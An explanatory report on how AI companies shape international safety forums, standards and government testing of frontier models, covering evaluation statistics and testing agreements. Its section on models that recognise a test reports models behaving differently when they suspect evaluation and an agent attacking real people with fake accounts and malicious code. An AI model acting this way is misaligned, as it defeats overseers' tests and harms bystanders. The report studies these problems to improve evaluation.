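# How AI companies take part in international safety forums and shape standards for safety and security testing

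## The bodies, the documents and why companies take part

AI safety forums are the summits, institutes, associations and committees in which governments, companies and researchers work out how to test advanced artificial intelligence for danger. AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sit in most of these bodies or work closely with them. The law rarely requires them to take part, but methods developed in the forums can end up in legislation, which gives large developers a good reason to do so.

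The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, defines them instead as highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The two definitions cover much the same systems when a model is new. Once better models overtake it, it no longer meets the first definition, but it keeps any dangerous capabilities it had and so can still meet the second.

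An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. A fairly typical example is DualChem, which the testing company Scale AI released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered half the questions correctly; the best scored about 67%. Scale's researchers also studied the models' behaviour. They expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models mostly answered even the questions they recognised as dual-use. Scale wanted to learn about "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows, but scores on written questions are only indirect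 evidence of it.

DualChem is a safety test because it concerns harm from a model's behaviour or misuse. Security testing concerns attacks, either on the model (someone steals it, or plants a hidden backdoor in it) or through it (someone uses it to break into a network). The two overlap in practice. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the US government had settled the details of voluntary tests of how well leading American models can hack. The news came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The headline calls these "safety tests" and the first line calls them "cybersecurity tests". Both terms are defensible, because a model that breaks into a stranger's computers is a safety failure for its developer as well as a security problem for the stranger.

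### Four kinds of body

Government summits are the most visible forums. The host decides whom to invite, heads of government and chief executives attend, and the main result is a declaration. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations signed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it contained no concrete commitments. Companies make separate promises. Fortune (2026) reported that Indian firms and global frontier developers endorsed two voluntary undertakings in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

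At a government testing institute, technical staff do their own testing of AI models. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Companies cannot join it, but they can sign agreements to share models with it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done so, according to an essay by Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow at the policy institute CEPA, which published it. The institute can choose its tests and publish its findings, but it cannot impose decisions on companies, so it cannot delay a release.

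Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its official name has been CAISSI since autumn 2026, though many documents still use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's main point of contact in the US government and says it is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Until such a bill passes, an administration can reshape the centre more or less at will. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union also belong to a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and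 Science ("the Network"), which works on common methods. Companies talk to the Network at workshops but are not members.

In industry groups the roles are reversed, with companies as members and governments as guests. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading developers, writes safety and security practices for frontier models. Such a group can decide what to publish and what its members say they will do, but it cannot bind anyone outside the group and relies mostly on reputation to hold its own members to their word.

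Formal standards committees are the oldest and slowest kind of body. The central one for AI is Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), which two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run jointly. Its members are national delegations with one vote each. Companies take part by getting their engineers into a delegation, but formally have no vote of their own. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* lists three drawbacks: the committee takes up only work that its members propose and approve, it typically revises a standard every five years, and readers usually have to pay for the text. Companies can also choose where they do this work, and some major US firms gave up on the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that also writes standards, amid complaints that its loose procedures let through poor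 or politically motivated proposals.

### Four kinds of document

The resulting documents differ greatly in how binding they are, though news reports tend to call them all "standards". Company policies are the least binding. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines how the company manages the most serious risks from its models, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

The next type is the best-practice document, which is guidance published without a formal vote. NIST has a draft of this kind on how to evaluate the uplift that AI gives, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Anyone may comment, including companies, and NIST decides what to do with the comments. A consensus standard carries more weight because a recognised body has approved it under rules on openness, balance and objections. SC 42 has published several, including guidance on risk management and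 on assessing the robustness of neural networks.

A standard has the most force when a law cites it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* explains that standards are voluntary, but the criteria in them can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. The European Union has taken this approach with its AI Act, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have the task of writing the supporting standards. An idea can begin as one company's internal procedure and pass through published guidance and a committee draft before it becomes a legal benchmark, and it is much easier to change early in that process than at the end.

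### From Bletchley to New Delhi, and from "safety" to "measurement"

The present arrangement began in November 2023, when Britain held the first major AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up its AI safety institute. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and leading companies made voluntary safety commitments. The institutes then met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to found what they called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's mission statement (2024) builds expressly on the Seoul statement of intent. Paris hosted the third summit in February 2025, New Delhi hosted the fourth a year later, and Geneva will host the next in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

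According to TIME (2026), organisers first intended the summits as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. By the New Delhi summit, the focus had moved from safety towards adoption and economic development, according to Brookings (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the turn away from "theoretical hazards". The disclosures about breached systems that Anthropic and OpenAI made in August made those hazards look less theoretical.

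The institutes changed their names over the same period. Britain's went from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, which UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* took as a signal of its focus on national security. In June the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented this as a break with a period when, Lutnick said, national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Network changed its name in December because, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. The word "Measurement" probably also helps diplomatically, since governments that disagree about how much to regulate can still agree on how to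 measure.

Carvao (2025) read the American renaming as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the opposite view, that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. The duties listed in the Commerce Department's statement partly support both readings. The centre kept its evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that makes it easier to set aside dangers nobody has yet demonstrated. It also gained the duty of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which makes it partly a trade advocate.

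The latest American change looks shallower. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The wording of its published duties is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the new label as part of a wider effort by the president and technology executives to improve the industry's image. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used "AI".

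### What each side wants

Most of all, governments want access to the companies' models. NIST (2026) described the testing agreements that CAISI expanded in May and explained that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help, but if the model only refuses, an evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the government expects to learn from them how American AI compares with foreign AI.

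Officials need expertise too. DualChem came out of a joint research agreement under which the government chose the subject, chemistry, and Scale supplied the skill in building tests. Officials also need computing power, because running a large model through thousands of long tasks is expensive and their budgets are small. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

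The companies say they want tests whose results they can compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that an assessment should disclose which system the evaluators tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. Without those details, two laboratories can report different scores for the same model and both be right.

They also want fewer duplicate audits. CEPA's essay warns of a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes if every government develops its own. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects, promises lower costs from the Appia Foundation, a new body meant to write common criteria for checking AI products against standards. The aim is for a company to produce its evidence once and reuse it down the supply chain.

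The benefit with the clearest example is early warning. According to CEPA, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. National institutes can also draw on secret information about threats that no company has. OpenAI recently gave a larger reason for taking part, writing that work inside individual laboratories will not be enough and that the industry needs shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, which a common rule could prevent.

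OpenAI's own list of the bodies it belongs to shows how widely one company spreads itself. Besides its testing partnerships with CAISI and UK AISI, it names nine:

| Body | Main business | OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Formal international AI standards | Participant |
| NIST-led AI Consortium | Measurement and evaluation of AI | Participant |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety and security practice for frontier models | Co-founder |
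| Appia Foundation | Criteria for checking AI products against standards | Co-founder |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Shared formats for AI agents | Co-founder |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Protecting AI systems from attack | Participant |
| Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity | Records of where images and other media came from | Steering committee member |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Internet protocols | Contributor |
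| FIDO Alliance | Logging in without passwords | Contributor |

Only the first four bodies on the list have much to do with how anyone evaluates a model, so the company's part in testing for danger is smaller than the length of the list suggests. The last two would exist in much the same form without chatbots. The Agentic AI Foundation is still an example of how companies can have influence through such bodies. When OpenAI set it up with Anthropic and the payments company Block, it contributed AGENTS.md, its own format for giving instructions to AI agents, and the neutral foundation became responsible for the format.

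Critics similarly suspect that companies join in setting safety standards so that the eventual rule will describe what they already do, a danger usually called regulatory capture. A related suspicion is that voluntary cooperation serves to keep binding law away, and the American administration has been open about preferring cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord relies on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the results. By then, according to ABC News, CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, and some critics feared that officials would soften the centre's findings to suit the industry.

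Some of the companies' conduct doesn't fit this picture well. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which a firm that wanted weak testers would be unlikely to do. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, has written approvingly of the frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have advanced, and wants them to lead to a single national standard. A single standard would also be cheaper to comply with than fifty, and it could be stricter or laxer than the state laws, depending on who drafts it.

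## What a test must do to count as scientific

It is hard to judge whether companies improve or weaken safety tests without knowing what makes a test good. Most of the requirements are older than AI, and psychologists and engineers have debated them for decades. An evaluator should state the test's purpose, show that it measures what it is meant to measure and that the result holds outside the test setting, and describe the test well enough for others to repeat it. The evaluator should also get the model to perform as well as it can, grade its work correctly, and report how much chance could have affected the score.

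NIST has tried to turn most of this into instructions for testing AI. On 30 January 2026 it released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and in an automated evaluation software gives the tasks to the model and grades its answers. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Comments closed on 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the January draft in July, and no final version appears to have been released by early December.

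Companies had some influence on that text before the public could comment on it. According to the notice, the practices reflect CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. Their influence isn't necessarily a flaw, since people who have run such tests know where the tests go wrong.

NIST's draft best practices cover the work in order, from defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, to running the test, to analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026) highlights the main requests in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Evaluators should record what each benchmark actually measures, consider carefully whether to give a model internet access, report the uncertainty in their scores and keep their claims within the scope of the test. NIST also cautions that automated benchmarks suit structured,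 checkable and stable tasks, and work less well where conditions change, grading is subjective or people are part of what the evaluator wants to study. Some of the worst dangers involve these conditions. For example, an automated benchmark alone cannot show how much a model would help an amateur in a real laboratory.

### A purpose, and the right thing to measure

The right number to report depends on the purpose of the test. A firm choosing a chatbot for its customers mainly wants to know how well the model does on average. Someone assessing a dangerous capability may care more about the best or worst the model can do. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question in one attempt out of 50. Its average score is only 2%, but if the attempts are independent, a user who asks 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one usable answer.

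Once the purpose is clear, the evaluator has to define the "construct", the thing to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, is only a proxy for uplift, because the score doesn't depend on what a would-be poisoner already knows or can do with laboratory equipment. The 800-2 draft would have evaluators state whether a benchmark measures the construct itself or is a proxy for it. An uplift study measures uplift more directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. Such studies are slower and more expensive, and NIST published a separate draft on them in November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

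A test can mismeasure its construct, the property it is meant to measure, by leaving out part of it or by measuring something else as well. A quiz about software vulnerabilities leaves out most of what makes a hacker dangerous, including the patience to attack the same target in many different ways. If a grader rejects a correct answer to a maths problem because the model didn't put it in a box, the score partly measures whether the model follows formatting rules.

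These faults are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps in construct validity. The reviewers looked at the phenomenon each benchmark was meant to capture, the tasks, the metric and the claims that its makers drew from the results. They ended with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

- define the phenomenon;
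- measure that phenomenon and nothing else;
- build a representative set of tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for test questions to leak into training data;
- use statistical methods to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the claim of construct validity.

It is a little alarming that the list has to begin there, but the review covers only published benchmarks. Companies and government institutes keep some of their most sensitive tests private, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether those are better or worse.

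### Outside the test setting, and a second time

External validity means that a result holds outside the conditions of the test. If a model breaks into a practice network that nobody is defending, that is good evidence about real undefended networks, but weaker evidence about a bank whose security staff would notice the intrusion. A test can also understate the danger. If the evaluators give the model an hour and a criminal would give it a month, a failure in the test is poor evidence of safety.

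Small changes in test conditions can affect results more than large ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested as agents that carry out tasks with tools. The agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that stopped responding, but could fail when someone reworded the request. A benchmark with one fixed wording for each task would miss these failures. How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on its use. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

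A result should also be reproducible, so that another evaluator who follows the published description gets roughly the same answer. With AI, even the original evaluator may get a different answer on a second try, because models usually generate their words partly at random. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and found that the same agent, under identical conditions, frequently produced different outcomes. A single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same 30 tasks out of 100 from one that fails a different 30 every time, since both score 70%. A developer can find and fix the first agent's weak spots, but users of the second can't predict when it will fail.

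The researchers also compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally. They call their findings preliminary, and the newest of those models is now about a year old, so the gap may have changed. Still, a rising benchmark score was not a safe guide to consistency in those models, and it can't be assumed to be one for newer models.

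Others can repeat a test only if the evaluator publishes the kind of detail that OpenAI has called for, along with the exact prompts and settings. Leaderboards, company blogs and academic papers use incompatible formats and often leave out details readers need. An older project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), addressed this by running a common set of tests on many models. It raised coverage across models from 17.9% to 96%, according to Kili Technology, an AI data supplier.

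Outsiders can access a closed model only through its developer. Once the developer withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a test of it. Reproducing a result therefore depends on the company's cooperation, even when the original evaluator was independent.

### Getting the model's best work, and grading it

Capability elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not underestimate its abilities. NIST calls this performance optimisation. Evaluators try better prompts, provide tools, allow more reasoning time or several attempts, and use versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

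Suppose a model could answer 80% of 100 chemistry questions but refuses 30 of them on safety grounds. If it gets 80% of the other 70 right and the grader counts refusals as failures, it scores 56%. The usual margin of error is about 10 points either side, so the range of plausible values is well below 80%. Adding more questions would only narrow the range around 56%, which understates what the model can do.

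Whether 56% is wrong depends on the purpose of the test. It fairly measures what an ordinary user could get from the model with its safeguards working, but it badly understates what a thief could get from a stolen copy after removing the safeguards.

Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they try 40 prompts on the test questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. They can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score. Elicitation also makes fair comparison harder, since the prompt that works best for one model may work badly for another. As a reasonable compromise, the Network's guidance suggests that evaluators always grade different models in the same way, but can vary the prompts when they want to find out what each model can do.

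It is hard to know when to stop trying to elicit a model's best performance, because a failure may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the evaluators have not found the right way to ask. The developer usually knows best how to get good work out of its own model, but it also benefits from a low score on a dangerous task, so its help with elicitation is valuable and needs checking.

Grading can go wrong because benchmarks contain wrong answer keys and impossible tasks. Kili Technology reported that a later version of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems, left out many of the original tasks because human reviewers found them ambiguous or infeasible. Failing one of those tasks was not evidence that a model lacked skill. The Princeton researchers found a similar fault in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, when they tested whether agents could predict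 their own successes. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, almost every agent's prediction score improved.

Evaluators often use another language model to grade open-ended answers. They then need to compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Grading errors distort the result even when they don't favour any model. If the grader is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, a true score of 80% becomes 77% and a true score of 84% becomes about 81%. Bias is worse, because a grader biased towards long answers will favour the most long-winded model, and adding more questions won't correct this.

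### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 independent questions correctly. With another 100 questions of the same kind, the score would probably have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion *p* on *n* questions it is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true figure. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the interval to about 2.5 points either side. Using ten times as many questions makes the score only about three times as precise, because the error shrinks with the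 square root of the number of questions.

Now suppose a second model scores 84% on a separate set of 100 questions. Both scores contain error, and the standard error of the difference combines the two:

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.054

The second model's lead is therefore 4 points, plus or minus 10.6. The second model could be almost 15 points better or more than 6 points worse, so the test has not established which model is ahead.

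Giving both models the same questions helps, because a set that happens to be easy is then easy for both. Only the questions on which the models differ affect the comparison. If both models get the same 78 questions right and the same 14 wrong, while the second alone solves six and the first alone solves two, the second model's lead is still 4 points. But its standard error is now √((0.08 − 0.04²)/100) = 0.028, about half the earlier figure. The table shows the second model's lead, in percentage points with a 95% margin, if those proportions hold for larger tests.

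| Questions per model | Separate sets | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 ± 10.6 | 4 ± 5.5 |
| 500 | 4 ± 4.8 | 4 ± 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4 ± 3.4 | 4 ± 1.7 |

One hundred questions are too few to establish the lead, even if both models answer the same ones. Five hundred are enough, but only if the questions are shared. How much sharing helps depends on how often the two models fail the same questions, and it would hardly help if their failures were unrelated.

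These figures are correct only if the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. If 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, each group about a different passage, a model that misreads a passage may get all five of its questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers in a group, the variance triples, and the interval for the 80% score widens to about 66% to 94%.

### The questions on the test and the questions behind it

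The calculation above treats the 100 questions as a sample from a larger class. Sometimes an evaluator cares only about the questions on the test, and then the calculation changes. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) named the two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its accuracy across all possible questions similar to those.

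A small example shows why the difference matters. Out of 100 questions, a model always gets 70 right, always gets ten wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its average is 80%. The variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.05 comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question and 0.11 from differences between questions. If the evaluators run every question *K* times, the standard errors are:

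- for benchmark accuracy, √(0.05/(100*K*));
- for generalised accuracy, √((0.11 + 0.05/*K*)/100).

With one run, the two errors are 2.2 and 4.0 points. With ten runs, they are 0.7 and 3.4. Even a million runs would leave the larger error, the one for generalised accuracy, at about 3.3 points, because evaluators learn nothing about other questions by repeating the same ones.

The simple formula therefore gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, as NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of 800-3. The formula is valid for generalised accuracy, but evaluators can get a narrower interval by running each question more times. NIST also found that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. So a company could truthfully report that its model beat a rival's on a benchmark by a statistically significant margin, and still have no good evidence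 that the model is better at that kind of question.

For safety, generalised accuracy is usually the more relevant of the two, since an attacker will not stick to the questions on the test. But it doesn't guarantee external validity, because it is calculated as if the benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a larger pool. People who write benchmarks usually write questions that they find interesting or that a computer can grade.

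To estimate these quantities, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. In the simplest version, the statistical model assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of success, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose an AI model has odds of 4 to 1 on a question of average difficulty. On a question that is harder by a factor of four its odds are even, and on one that is easier by the same factor they are 16 to 1, or 94%. The analyst fits the equation to all the answers at once and gets an estimate of each AI model's underlying ability, the difficulty of every question and the spread of the difficulties. Averaging the chance of success over that spread gives the generalised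 accuracy.

The NIST team tested this method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (mainly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower. The added precision comes from extra assumptions and is only as reliable as they are, though analysts can check some of them against the data.

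The by-products may prove more useful than the narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the models found the chemistry questions particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to what the models found difficult. Either people and machines struggle with different things or the labels are poor, and both possibilities matter to anyone claiming that a model performs "at expert level". On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about simple data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, but the models were fairly consistent on any one question. On the fallacy task, they were more likely to answer the same question differently on different tries.

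### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Statistics of this kind account for chance, but they do not reveal that a model has already seen the test. Suppose half of a 100-question benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, and the model remembers all 50 answers. If it can solve 60% of new questions, it will score 80%, and the interval from 72% to 88% will exclude its true ability of 60%. Researchers call this kind of leak contamination. It can happen without any cheating by the developer, because benchmark questions spread across the web, where developers collect much of their training data. Internet access during a test creates a similar problem, since the model may look up the answers.

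The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will focus at first on large vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, so it doesn't yet do much for tests of dangerous capabilities. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors or repeating the test, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions.

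A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen quickly. Kili Technology reports that scores on SWE-bench rose from 1.96% to 71.7% in a single year. When scores are close to the maximum, a few faulty questions can determine the ranking.

While models do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer can cite a low score as a reason to release a model. Once the test saturates and every new model does well, developers lose that reason, and evaluators cannot use the test to measure how much more dangerous the latest model is than its predecessor. Evaluators then need a harder test, which takes time to write and may saturate in turn.

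### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models may be able to recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that detects signs of a test could behave better than usual or hide what it can do, and either would make the result unreliable.

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published research on how easily people can catch AI agents doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

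A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and the 96% figure alone does not show that the model changed its behaviour. For a stricter measure, Anthropic's investigators examine the model's internal workings with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The Institute for Security and Technology's earlier *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and other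 high-stakes behaviour, where evaluators most need honest results. The 43% figure can be compared directly with those for the three earlier models, but the 29% and 96% figures come from different tests and measures, so they don't form a trend.

Evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it suspects a test. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Mythos 5, described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". The essay by cheema argues that the company reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how this affects its behaviour. That is a serious omission. For example, a hypothetical model might never misbehave when it suspects a test but misbehave 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in about 0.4% of them. In ordinary use,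 where it has little reason for suspicion, the rate could approach 10%.

Restricting the analysis to runs in which the model did not suspect a test helps only a little, because just 40 of 1,000 runs would remain. Even if none of those 40 had an incident, the true rate could still be about 7%. They may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict good behaviour during testing.

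When a model suspects that it is being tested, its bad behaviour is easier to interpret than its good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the victims of its attacks were imaginary and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

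### What a document can settle now

A testing standard could already cover much of the routine work. It could require evaluators to state their purpose before they start, record the model version and settings, run each task several times, compare models on the same questions, and publish an uncertainty interval with every score. Checking an automated grader against human graders and keeping some questions private are also well understood. The 800-2 draft already contains much of this, and evaluators could adopt the statistical methods in 800-3 without waiting for further research on AI.

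A standard that named particular benchmarks would soon be out of date, since SC 42 revises its standards only about every five years and SWE-bench went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in one year. Standardising how evaluators choose and report tests makes more sense than prescribing the questions. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, takes this approach, setting out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

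A standard can require evaluators to give reasons for thinking that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the right thing, but those reasons have to come from research that compares test scores with what people actually manage to do with a model. It can also make evaluators disclose how many prompts they tried and how much computing power they used for elicitation, but nobody yet knows how to show that the effort was enough. AI agents add to the difficulty. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the Network was still discussing open questions about how to evaluate them when it met in Seoul in July.

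Evaluation awareness is the furthest from having a standard. Anthropic and UK AISI measure it differently, and no accepted method exists for correcting a score once a model has recognised the test.

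## How companies open their models to government testers

American and British government testers can test a new model before its release only if the developer chooses to give them access. The developer and the testers agree on which version the testers get, how long they have it and what information they receive, and those terms limit what the testers can conclude. Little about most of these tests is public. The 2025 tests of OpenAI's models are the easiest to follow from start to finish, because the company, NIST and reporters have each described parts of them.

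### The agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government was to receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in return. The Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

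CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such a memorandum usually records an intention to cooperate, and either side can generally withdraw. Axios also noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. A company that expects compulsory checks has a reason to agree to voluntary ones, though there is no direct evidence that this motivated the three new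 signatories.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. CAISI's agreements also cover assessments after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release. The total also doesn't measure how much testing CAISI did, since an evaluation could mean two days with one benchmark or two months of attacks on a model's safeguards.

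UK AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023. According to its review of 2025, the British government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that all include commitments to work with the institute. In late 2025 the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning.

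These arrangements involve a good deal of joint research as well as inspection. Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes and set out the terms in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft and CAISI will develop methods for adversarial assessments, in which testers look for misuse and unexpected behaviour. They will also build shared datasets and workflows. With UK AISI, Microsoft will study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft will therefore help write some of the methods that government testers use on its own models. The testers gain help from engineers who know how such systems fail, but they need enough expertise of their own to notice if a jointly written method is too lenient.

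### What the company hands over

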